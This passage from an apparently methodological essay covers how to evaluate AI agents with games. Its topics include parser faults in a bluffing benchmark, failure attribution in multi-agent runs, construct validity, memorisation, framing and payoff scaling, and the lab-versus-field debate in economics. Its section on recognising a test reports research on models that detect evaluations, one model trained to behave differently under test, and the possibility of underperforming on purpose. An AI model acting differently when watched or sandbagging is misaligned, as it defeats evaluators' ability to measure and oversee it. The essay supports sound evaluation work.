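### How much the solved game helped

The case shows that using a solved game does not prevent serious errors. In two of the five faults, the known answer was part of the problem. In one, a wrong equilibrium made meaningless numbers look like a confirmed prediction. In the other, the software hid a model's failure to answer by filling in the correct equilibrium bid, which it would not have had in an open-ended market.

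Pechon-Elkins and Chun could find the wrong target because the game had a computable answer. They solved the game that the software actually ran, and a separate calculation confirmed that neither player could gain by switching strategy. Nobody could do the same for Anthropic's market in employees' belongings. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found the other faults by comparing the results with the raw replies, which is possible in any test that keeps complete records, but is easier in a small game. When a legal move is a number from 1 to 6, a program can check every recorded move against the reply it came from, whereas checking whether a summary of a long negotiation is accurate takes judgement.

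This is only one benchmark, and its builders had kept their records and were willing to retract their own findings. It shows that a plausible paper can contain five such faults at once, but not how often game-based tests contain them.

### Finding the fault in an open-ended run

Parser faults also occur outside games. *MASLab* (2025) examined one multi-agent system that had done unusually badly with a small model, and found that format errors caused about 20% to 57% of its failures, depending on the question set. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 50 failed runs on web tasks. Nine had parser or interface faults, and four had too little recorded to judge. In the other 37, the labels were too coarse to establish the cause firmly.

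Researchers have tried to automate the search for causes. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, human experts named the agent and the step responsible. They looked for a decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, and chose the earliest if there were several. In one run, a browsing agent retrieved a ranking of films, another agent overlooked one of the entries, and the team reported five matching films instead of six. The decisive error was the oversight, which the final answer only repeated.

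The three annotators spent 84 hours on this, or nearly half an hour per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers. Language models did much worse. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. In the longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step was close to zero. The methods were more useful across many runs. In the one system Zhang and colleagues examined in this way, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors.

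Cemri and Pan (2025) classified failures by kind but did not trace where each one began. Their taxonomy, MAST, comes with 1,642 recorded runs and has 14 kinds of failure in three categories, which cover system design, coordination between agents and verification of results. The kinds include repeating steps, losing the conversation history and ignoring another agent's input. Annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But people can agree that an agent repeated a step without knowing whether this caused the failure. The kinds of failure that occur also depend on how the system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three of the kinds don't arise when each agent keeps its own private record of events.

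Better methods and fuller records have since improved the results. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably explained from the logs, which contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. They recorded both the agents' inputs and outputs for 220 new failures. With these complete records, an automated method identified the step that caused the failure 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs and no background information about the system. Letting it re-run parts of the failed task raised its accuracy from 30% to 33%.

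*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best 2026 results on Who&When. Its method maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, marks suspicious steps and traces how each error spread. It named the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the right step in 52.7%, so an evaluator who relied on it would blame the wrong step in nearly half of all failures. The same language model found the right step only 17.9% of the time when it just read the whole log, so much of the improvement is due to the method.

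Some failures may also have no single cause. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent accepts it. By their definition, Zhang and colleagues would blame the agent that invented the fact, because that was the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several explanations can be valid at once and that methods should return a set of them.

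One way to know what caused a failure is to cause it deliberately. Who&When Pro, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. Each run is therefore a test with a known answer, even though the tasks are much more complex than a payoff table. Deng and colleagues found the right step in 80.3% of a sample of 300.

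Test runs with inserted errors can also be flawed, because inserting an error can leave traces that give away its location. In one system examined in *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these runs scored almost perfectly, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. Models not trained on them lost at most 9 points, so they were mostly not using this clue. A high score alone would not have shown whether a model was using it.

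Results on artificial failures may not carry over to natural ones either. On another dataset, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that saw only the words of the current turn. Each got 50.3% of the failures right, but the classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Their overall scores matched only because of the dataset's mix of inserted and natural errors.

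Random assignment, as in Anthropic's market, can show that a stronger model completes more deals, but explaining a particular bad deal is much harder. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states in its title that such an explanation requires actually running the agent with the suspected cause changed. One run isn't enough, because models behave randomly. If correcting a step raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, an evaluator needs about 97 runs with the correction and 97 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

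### How many games a comparison needs

Solved games also have to be repeated many times, as the sample-size calculation in the bluffing benchmark shows. Pechon-Elkins and Chun rated models on the Elo scale used in chess. A player with a 50-point advantage should win with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)) ≈ 0.572

which is only 0.072 above an even chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an observed win rate will be far from the true one. After n independent games, the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). Setting ε to 0.072 and requiring this chance to be at most 5% gives

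n ≥ ln(40)/(2 × 0.072²) ≈ 355.8

so each pair of models must play 356 games. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, but the number is reasonable. A conventional significance test would need roughly 380 games for an 80% chance of detecting the same gap.

In the benchmark, each pair of models played 10 to 18 games of each type. With 18 games, the same inequality only guarantees an error below 32 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish two models about 260 rating points apart. Pechon-Elkins and Chun pooled each model's results against all its opponents, which helps, but a typical rating still had a standard error of 40 points. If the errors in two such ratings are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about 57 points. The first version's claim that gaps of more than 50 points are reliably detectable was therefore wrong.

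Playing 356 games between each pair of the seven models would take 7,476 games of each type, about four times the total number of games in the benchmark. This is feasible for short games between language models, but an evaluator who runs only a few loses much of the advantage that games offer for tracing causes.

### Checks on the fixture

Before trusting any score, an evaluator should recompute the equilibrium from the rules in the software rather than from the paper's description. Pechon-Elkins and Chun first tried their solver on games they could check by hand, such as matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors. They then calculated the payoffs in the bluffing game by a second method and got the same results. These checks were worthwhile even for such a small game, because their original target had been wrong by a factor of nearly two.

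Scripted players can test the rest of the test setup. A script that never replies is especially useful because it shows how the software handles a missing reply. The table lists some simple scripts and what they would have revealed about the first version.

| Script | Correct result | Result in the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Never replies in the bluffing game | Missing data | A claim of 1 |
| Never replies in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Missing data | Defection |
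| Never replies in the auction | Missing data | The equilibrium bid |
| Always bluffs with a low number in the reworded game | 100% bluffing | 0% bluffing |
| Best reply to the published equilibrium | No gain | A gain of about 1.05 points per round |

Two scripts that play the correct equilibrium should also average 1.375 points each per round. This check wouldn't expose the silent replies, because neither script is ever silent. An evaluator also needs scripts that misbehave.

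During the real test, a validity mask marks each recorded move as valid only if it matches the model's raw reply. Pechon-Elkins and Chun excluded a model's results in a game from their ratings if fewer than half of its moves were valid. Evaluators should report the share of valid moves beside every score, because a low share can change what the score means.

Masking removes invalid moves but can't replace them with valid ones. GPT-5-mini gave a valid answer in only 14% of its bluffing moves, and those may have been its easiest rounds. Its opponents had also responded to moves it never chose, and masking GPT-5-mini's rows doesn't undo this. The remedy is to replay the games with a higher token limit. Kimi K2.5, the successor to Kimi K2, gave no empty replies when Pechon-Elkins and Chun later tested it in the bluffing game.

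## What scores on games measure

Even with a fair standard and working software, a score on a game may not measure what evaluators want it to measure, such as how well an agent reasons about other players or how readily it cooperates. This is the question of construct validity. An agent may do well because it remembers the game, or badly because it can't write its answer in the required format. Its play may also change with the story around the game, the size of the payoffs or whether it suspects it is being tested.

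### Checking a score against other evidence

Psychologists have long had to validate tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They do this partly by comparing a score with other scores or with a theory.

Convergent validity means that different measures of the same property agree. An evaluator can test whether an agent can play a mixed strategy by asking for its probabilities or by watching it choose many times. In Foster's matching pennies experiment, models often worked out the right probabilities and then picked the same action almost every time. The two measures disagree, so they can't both measure the ability to mix.

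Discriminant validity means that a score doesn't just repeat a measure of something else. If cooperation rates rose and fell with skill in competitive games, a cooperation score would add little. The 25 models in Affonso's study performed similarly in competitive games but cooperated at very different rates, so the cooperation rate must reflect something besides competitive skill, though not necessarily a willingness to cooperate.

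Theoretical validity means that behaviour changes as theory predicts when the circumstances change. In the two-by-two game worked out earlier, Row receives 3 when both players choose action 1. Suppose the evaluator raises this to 6. Column is now indifferent when

6x − 2(1 − x) = 1 − 2x

where x is the probability that Row plays action 1. This gives x = 3/10, so Row should play the improved action less often than before, 30% of the time instead of 43%. If Row kept to 43%, Column could always choose action 2 and hold Row to 1/7 per play, when Row could have secured 2/5. An agent that had memorised 3/7 would not adjust, and one that was drawn to the bigger prize would move the wrong way.

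Researchers often introduce benchmarks without evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any such evidence, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Most articles defined the property they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About a third compared the benchmark with others of the same kind.

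Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made such comparisons using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. In one analysis, a shared score format, such as multiple choice, had about twice the effect of a shared concept, such as reasoning, on how similarly two benchmarks ranked models (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The rankings from one bias benchmark were also more like those from reasoning tests than those from other bias tests. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get it wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Cooperation scores can also have more than one cause, since an agent that chooses at random looks fairly cooperative.

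All 56 benchmarks used single-turn tasks, so they included no repeated games. But the finding about format could still apply to games. Models' scores on two games that both require a list of probabilities might correlate because some models are better at writing such lists.

Model size can also produce agreement. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) shows that when researchers extract underlying abilities from many benchmark scores, the dominant one is often a proxy for the number of parameters. A game on which larger models do better may therefore measure general capability. To show that it measures strategic reasoning specifically, an evaluator would need to find differences in score between models of similar size and general ability.

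### Remembering the answer

Nie and colleagues tested whether Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was relying on memory. It played textbook games perfectly. They then gave it newly generated zero-sum payoff tables with no name or story, 50 of each size. It succeeded on 34% of the 2×2 tables, 18% of the 3×3 tables and 2% of the 5×5 tables.

The standard for success was generous. The model had four attempts at each table, and the software kept the best one. The threshold described earlier, a rescaled exploitability below 0.10, also allows fairly large errors. Many small tables also need no mixing. If all the payoffs are different and in random order, an m×n table has an equilibrium in pure strategies with probability

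m! n! / (m + n − 1)!

which is 67% for 2×2, 30% for 3×3 and 4% for 5×5. The table below includes a simple rule that never mixes and always picks the action with the best worst case.

| Table size | Untrained model, best of four | Trained model, best of four | Trained model, first attempt | Best worst-case action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 34% | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| 3×3 | 18% | 97% | 84% | 74% |
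| 5×5 | 2% | 61% | 33% | 28% |
| 7×7 | 0% | 32% | 12% | 10% |

The rule beat the untrained model at every size. It passed 28% of the 5×5 tables, but only about 4% of such tables have an equilibrium without mixing, so some of its passing answers were only approximately correct.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the model had been recalling textbook answers. That is plausible, but the new tables were also harder, because they required arithmetic and two lists of probabilities, while a textbook game may require only the name of an action. A better test would give a model the same payoff table with and without the game's famous name. Adding three solved examples to the prompt cut success on 2×2 tables from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues suspect that the model copied the pattern of the examples instead of doing the calculation.

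The trained model in the table is the same model after it had practised on 2×2 and 3×3 games with a solver's answers. It never practised on larger games, so its improvement on them can't be due to memorised answers. Nie and colleagues also trained the model without solutions, rewarding it only for lower exploitability. Success on 5×5 games rose to an average of 37% across three training runs, which reached 58%, 40% and 14%.

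These percentages are a poor guide to what the best models can do, since frontier models do far better on solved games. The training result matters more for evaluators, because four hours of practice on a single graphics processor turned a model that failed almost every 5×5 table into one that passed most of them. A model's score may therefore show only whether a developer trained it on payoff tables.

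### The format of the answer

Even the trained model failed almost completely on 12×12 tables. It may have failed at strategy, or it may have been unable to cope with a long prompt or write two lists of twelve numbers. Nie and colleagues tested which explanation was right by making small games look large. The table below shows the two-by-two game from earlier, enlarged in the same way.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
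|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Row plays 2 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Row plays 3 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Row's third action is worse than its first whatever Column does, so Row never plays it. Column then has no reason to play its own third action, which always loses 4. The equilibrium probabilities are still 3/7 and 2/7, with zero for the new actions.

The trained model solved 95% of the 3×3 games that Nie and colleagues padded to 12×12 in this way, compared with about 1% of ordinary 12×12 games. It solved 6% when they filled the extra space with random payoffs instead. It still solved 83% of 3×3 games when they added irrelevant text to make the prompts as long as those for 12×12 games. Neither a long prompt nor a long answer was enough to make the model fail.

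Answer format did determine some other results. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave valid answers only 8% of the time and succeeded on about 1% of tables, so its score barely measured its strategy. When Nie and colleagues trained the nine-billion-parameter model on tables up to 5×5, it improved at 7×7, but its share of valid answers at 12×12 fell from 99% to zero. In a separate experiment, they trained it to write out its working first. At 12×12, 93% of its answers were then valid, but it succeeded in only 4% of the games.

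These failures come from the model, unlike the parser faults in the bluffing benchmark, but they can distort a score just as badly. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed asked for structured formats at least some of the time. They recommend testing separately whether a model can produce the format, and allowing retries. For a matrix game, an evaluator could supply a mixed strategy and ask the model to write it in the required format. If the model can't, its score in the game isn't a fair measure of its strategic ability.

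### The story and the size of the payoffs

Framing affects people too. In an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross, people cooperated at different rates in the same Prisoner's Dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) uses this experiment as a model for testing AI.

An early study, *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024), separated the effect of the story from that of the payoffs. It tested three models on four games, each presented in five settings, including a business meeting and a chat between friends. Each model played each of the 20 combinations 300 times. GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the setting than on the game. It defected even in a game where each player did better by cooperating, whatever the other did. GPT-4's choices depended more on the payoffs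 than GPT-3.5's did, but it mostly sorted the four games into two groups, cooperating in one and defecting in the other. Llama 2's choices depended on both the game and the setting.

Those models are obsolete, but large framing effects have persisted. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict. One emphasised the risk to the individual, and the other cooperation. The models chose one particular option 4.3% of the time in the first version and 68.8% of the time in the second. An evaluator who used only one version could have reported either figure as the models' tendency, depending on the version.

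Some results stay the same when a game is presented with a different story. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) recast repeated games as the decisions of a company's chief executive, and its main findings held. Those findings concerned what models inferred about their opponents, not whether the models cooperated. Framing may affect what an agent tends to do more than what it can do, but this comparison is too limited to establish that.

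A new story can give an agent good reasons to act differently, so it is hard to say how much the story should matter. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number is a cleaner test, because game theory predicts no change in play. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 Prisoner's Dilemmas of ten rounds each, in which copies of the same model tried to keep their penalties low. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the other player received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000.

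All five models violated the prediction. Cooperation changed substantially with the factor, often in opposite directions for different models. Random mistakes alone can't easily explain these opposite changes, because higher stakes should make every model more careful. The prompts also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more after being called selfish. With larger penalties, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated less after being called selfish.

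The prediction that cooperation won't change with the size of the penalties assumes that an agent's only goal is to minimize them. Han and colleagues presented the game as a criminal interrogation, and in that story an agent might treat a penalty of 10,000 quite differently from one of 0.1. Even so, a cooperation rate measured at one scale isn't a fixed trait of the model.

The effect of scale also varied between English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties while telling the agent to maximise its reward, so contradictory instructions may explain some of the variation.

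### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use and asked 12 models which were which. They measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest. Models may notice less when nobody asks them, so Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of all six models it examined also differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

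A model that recognises a test may still behave normally. The best evidence that recognition can change behaviour comes from experiments on models' internal activations. Li and colleagues cite several in which strengthening or suppressing the activity associated with test awareness changed safety-related behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This shows that the effect is possible, but not how common it is, because the researchers had trained the model to behave that way.

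The same paper cites contrary evidence from Knecht and colleagues, who found in 2026 that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. But models can recognise a test without saying so, so their statements are an incomplete measure of test awareness. At least one outside evaluator withheld an alignment assessment because the model appeared to have recognised the test.

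For games, the most direct evidence on whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it comes from Cobben and colleagues, who used stories about AI risks. They had Claude Sonnet 5 search the written reasoning of ten models for signs of this. It found them in 0.34% of cases overall and in no more than 2% for any model. These rates suggest that the models rarely gamed the test openly, but the search couldn't detect recognition that they didn't write down.

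Bare matrix games are probably easier to recognize as tests than realistic tasks are. Li and colleagues included no matrix games, but some of their questions suggest why, such as whether the person making the request seemed to have a genuine need for the answer and whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. For an anonymous payoff table, the answer to both is plainly no.

A model can also recognize realistic tasks as tests. Li and colleagues showed transcripts from benchmarks based on professional work and software repairs to GPT-5.4. The model identified a test about 90% of the time or more when asked where the transcript came from, but almost never when asked about the motive for the request.

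The game also affects how much test recognition distorts a score. In a zero-sum game, a model that recognizes the test still shows an ability if it plays as well as it can, although it could also underperform on purpose. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the same recognition could lead one model to cooperate to look safe and another to defect because that is the textbook answer. Test recognition may also help explain why Cobben and colleagues' models nearly always played the equilibrium once the stories were removed.

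### New tables and several stories

Evaluators can generate new payoff tables to rule out memorised answers. They can also shuffle a table's rows and columns, since the correct probabilities should move with them. When Nie and colleagues shuffled the tables they gave their trained models, the average change in score was at most 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither method stops a developer from training on the same kind of table. Testing on larger tables or a different type of game can show how far such training carries over, but developers can also train on any published format. A model can still recognise that an unfamiliar table is a test.

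Using several stories for each payoff table reduces the influence of any one story. *Same Game, Different Story* does this for matrix games. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) does something similar for longer tasks, presenting the same four-stage investigation as, for example, an IT fault or a murder mystery. The evaluator should report the spread of results as well as the average. In the voting problem, the average of 4.3% and 68.8% is about 37%, which is far from the result in either version. Even a full set of results doesn't show which story is most like the agent's future work, or whether a change in behaviour was a mistake or a sensible response to the story.

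Jia and colleagues fit two numbers to a model's choices to separate reasoning from context, one for how many steps ahead the model reasons and one for how strongly the context makes it respond to payoffs. In a symmetric game with two actions, however, the only data are how often the model chooses one action over the other, and many pairs of numbers fit that single frequency equally well. The method therefore needs games with more actions, or an assumption that one of the numbers stays the same across games.

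### Scoring the direction of change

Economists have faced a similar problem when surveying people about what they would pay for cleaner rivers or other things that nobody sells. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) propose using these economists' methods to evaluate language models on questions with no known answer. The evaluator changes something that ought to affect the answers and checks whether they move in the right direction, instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

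Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey about water quality. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a clean-up that would cost it a set annual tax for five years. Support should fall as the tax rises. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes all 600 times in the first round of tests, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. At that tax, Claude Sonnet 5's support fell to zero and GPT-5.6 Terra's fell to 8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o made a different mistake in five of eight comparisons, valuing the clean-up of a whole region less than the clean-up of the one local area it contained. Because the models were acting as advisers, Alexander and Kling could call these answers errors rather than personal preferences.

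The method could also work for games, but the evaluator has to choose the change carefully. Affonso's games include Prisoner's Dilemmas in which a lone defector gets 5, 6 or 7 points, while mutual cooperation always gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. Raising the lone defector's payoff should make an agent switch from defecting to cooperating if it expects the other player to defect and values that player's points at a fifth of its own. When the payoff is 5, cooperating is worth 5/5 = 1 to this agent and defecting is worth 1 + 1/5 = 1.2. When the payoff is 7, cooperating is worth 7/5 = 1.4 and becomes the better choice.

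A clearer test tells the agent that the other player will cooperate and raises only the agent's own reward for defecting, T. As before, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to an agent that values the other's points at a fraction w of its own, so the agent should switch to defecting when

T > 3 + 3w

An agent that cooperates when T is 4.5 and defects when it is 5.5 has a w between 0.5 and 0.83. If it cooperates again at 6.5, no value of w fits its choices. The evaluator can also multiply all the payoffs by ten or rename the actions, and check whether the agent still switches at the equivalent point.

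With this test, the evaluator doesn't have to decide how generous an agent should be, and an agent can't pass every version by remembering that defection is the equilibrium. It could still pass by applying a simple rule, such as defecting whenever the temptation is more than twice the reward for cooperating. It might also recognise the test and answer more consistently than it would elsewhere.

Consistency also doesn't make an answer correct. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every test of direction that Alexander and Kling could score, yet they valued clean water at about four and six times the average human figure. Two agents could likewise pass the game test with w values of 0.1 and 0.9, and the evaluator would still have to find out whether either agent was as generous in a real negotiation as in the game.

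## What laboratory games predict about people in the field

Experimental economists have long asked whether people who are generous in laboratory games are also generous elsewhere. Much of their evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. A player who cared only about money would give nothing, but usually more than 60% of players give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the money. Some economists took such results as evidence that concern for others matters in many real markets. Levitt and List (2007) replied in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* that the laboratory itself may make people more generous.

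### Why the laboratory might change behaviour

Levitt and List assume that people care about both money and doing the right thing. They write the satisfaction a person gets from an action a as

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

where W is the value of the money and M is the moral benefit, which is negative if the person thinks the action wrong. The moral part depends on the stakes v, the social norms n and the degree of scrutiny s. Suppose that keeping all $10 in a dictator game feels as bad as losing $2 when nobody is watching and as bad as losing $4 in front of an experimenter. If giving $3 is enough to avoid that feeling, the player gives it only when the experimenter is there.

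List tested how scrutiny affects sports-card dealers. A buyer offered a price, and the dealer chose how good a card to supply. In the laboratory, dealers appeared to act out of fairness, giving better cards to buyers who offered more although the rules didn't require it. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show without telling the dealers about the experiment. When a dealer there thought that the buyer couldn't have the card graded, or was unlikely to come back, a higher price brought little or no improvement in quality.

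Anonymity can have a similar effect. In one dictator game, 22 of 48 players gave at least $3 of their $10 under ordinary conditions. When the experimenters could not tell who had given what, 12 of 77 gave that much. Levitt and List note that other researchers' data cast doubt on this result.

People also bring their own context to a game, even when the experimenter has kept it out of the instructions. When researchers ran the same games in 15 small-scale societies, behaviour varied widely. The Orma of Kenya gave generously in a public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a shared fund, because it reminded them of the contributions their households make towards a new school or road.

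The size of the stakes sometimes matters too. Raising the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% to 20%, but raising it from $10 to $40 made no noticeable difference. Most participants are students who volunteer, and they may differ in either direction from the people who work in a given market. Chief executives in Costa Rica, for example, were more trusting in the laboratory than students were.

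Laboratory experiments also limit what people can do and for how long. In the dictator game, people give little if they can also take money from the other player, and many pay to avoid playing at all. In one field experiment, workers who received a "gift" from their employer worked harder than others for the first few hours, but not over the following days. A one-hour laboratory session would have shown only the extra effort.

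Levitt and List say that people may behave even better in front of their children or on television than in a laboratory, so laboratories may not always exaggerate generosity. They apply the same caution to field data, since a study of card dealers may reveal little about other markets.

### Camerer's reply

Colin Camerer, an economist at Caltech, answered that these factors matter less than Levitt and List suggest, and that experimenters can change most of them when they need to. He distinguishes a policy view, in which an experiment should forecast behaviour in a particular place, from a scientific view, in which it should uncover general principles. He considers it irrelevant on the scientific view whether a result carries over to the field. *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) summarises his argument.

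He also reviewed six close comparisons of laboratory and field studies and found no replicated evidence that laboratory results generally fail to match field results. Coppock and Green (2015) point out in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* that his standard of agreement varied. He accepted effects with the same sign in one comparison, effects of similar size in another, and a modest correlation in a third. Al-Ubaydli and List responded in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that nobody could draw strong conclusions without more field experiments. The lack of replicated failures doesn't prove much if few people have looked for them.

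Camerer's scientific view, like Smith's answers to his critics, suits people who are testing a theory, but it doesn't help justify using a game score as a forecast.

### The direction of an effect and its size

Kessler and Vesterlund think much of this debate wrongly focuses on whether the size of a laboratory effect carries over to other settings. Most laboratory experiments test whether a change makes an outcome go up or down, and few economists expect the size of the effect to be the same elsewhere. The direction carries over as long as nothing in the new setting reverses the effect, but the size carries over only under strict conditions, for instance if each extra unit of the cause adds the same amount to the outcome in all circumstances. Levitt and List largely agree that directions are likely to generalise.

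The direction of an effect can also reverse between the laboratory and the field. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one hidden bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Laboratory studies in the 1980s found that sealed bids earned the seller more, while a 1999 field study found the opposite. Elena Katok and Anthony Kwasnica later traced the disagreement to how fast the price fell in the Dutch auctions. It fell by 0.75% to 2% of its maximum every second in the original experiments, but by only about 5% a day in the field. When Katok and Kwasnica varied the speed in a laboratory, sealed bids earned more than Dutch auctions when the price fell quickly and less when it fell slowly.

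Theory and laboratory experiments indicated that charity auctions in which losing bidders also pay would raise more money than other methods. In the field they raised less, because many potential donors stayed away. The laboratory experiments were based on the assumption that everyone would take part.

Kessler and Vesterlund regard such cases as failures of the experimenters' models, not of laboratory methods, because the models left out something important. This distinction is useful to researchers, who can add the missing feature and try again, but a charity that relied on the first experiments would still have lost money.

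Coppock and Green compared the effects of experimental treatments in 12 studies carried out in parallel in the laboratory and the field. The rank correlation was 0.73, so treatments with larger effects in one setting tended to have larger effects in the other. They warn that the figure may be distorted because researchers choose which studies to compare and journals choose which results to publish.

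Even if the figure is right, games might still fail to identify generous people. Suppose seeing a list of earlier donors makes everyone give £1 more, both in the laboratory and on the street. The laboratory experiment would measure the effect of the list accurately, even if the people who gave most in the laboratory gave least on the street. Likewise, a game might correctly show that a new prompt makes an AI agent more cooperative without showing which of two agents will cooperate more in a market.

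List has since come to defend laboratory experiments. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) reports that the share of laboratory experiments in the *American Economic Review* has more than halved since 2000, and argues that this decline has gone too far. List holds that laboratory and field experiments estimate different quantities, so a difference between their results doesn't show that either is wrong.

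### The same people in both settings

The most direct way to find out whether a game identifies generous people is to observe the same people in the game and outside it. *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2019) reviewed studies that had done this. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the average correlation in that review was 0.14 and that 39.7% of the correlations were statistically significant.

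With a correlation of 0.14, a straight-line prediction from one measure accounts for about 2% of the variance in the other, because that share is the square of the correlation (0.14² = 0.0196). Someone could also pick two people at random and predict that the one who gave more in the game will give more in the field. If both measures follow a bell curve, that prediction will be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

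If games and field behaviour were unrelated, only about 5% of the correlations should have been significant, so the fact that 39.7% were suggests some connection. But researchers are more likely to publish a correlation than the lack of one, which may have raised both figures.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also ran their own experiment, which they describe in an earlier version of the paper, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015). They recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students in London, for three sessions in one week. In the second session, the participants played seven games for money. After the third, each person left the laboratory with £30 in cash and met a research assistant. Depending on the day, the assistant asked for help carrying boxes, the use of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself.

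Most people were helpful, with 88% carrying the boxes and 70% lending their phone. Only one of 48 correlations between a game decision and a field behaviour was significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. The 2023 paper reports that the published version found none. But about two-thirds of the correlations between different game decisions were significant, so people were fairly consistent within the laboratory but not between the laboratory and the encounter outside.

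Each field situation involved only 44 to 73 people, too few to rule out a weak relationship. With 50 people, a test would detect a true correlation of 0.14 only about one time in six. Still, if every true correlation had been that high, 48 tests should have produced several significant results.

### Bringing the field into the game

Wang and Navarro-Martinez tried to improve the prediction by making the dictator game more like a particular field situation. They recruited 440 people at a university in Barcelona. After a later session, participants received €15 in notes and coins and walked through a square where a woman was collecting for charity. A few weeks later they received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded which links they clicked.

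Before this, most participants had played one or two of four versions of the game, each with about €5 to give away. In the standard version, they could give the money to another participant. In the second, they could give it to a medical charity, so that the recipient was in real need. The third also made them earn the money by typing sequences of characters. In the fourth, they received their earnings in coins, and a woman with a donation box asked them for a contribution as they left the laboratory.

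| Version of the game | Average gift | Correlation with donations in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | €1.38 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Charity receives the money | €2.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Players also earn the money | €1.34 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Players also meet the collector | €1.21 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The last version accounted for about 42% of the variance in donations, compared with about 4% for the standard game. Under the same bell-curve assumption, someone using a game with a correlation of 0.65 would correctly pick the more generous of two people about 73% of the time.

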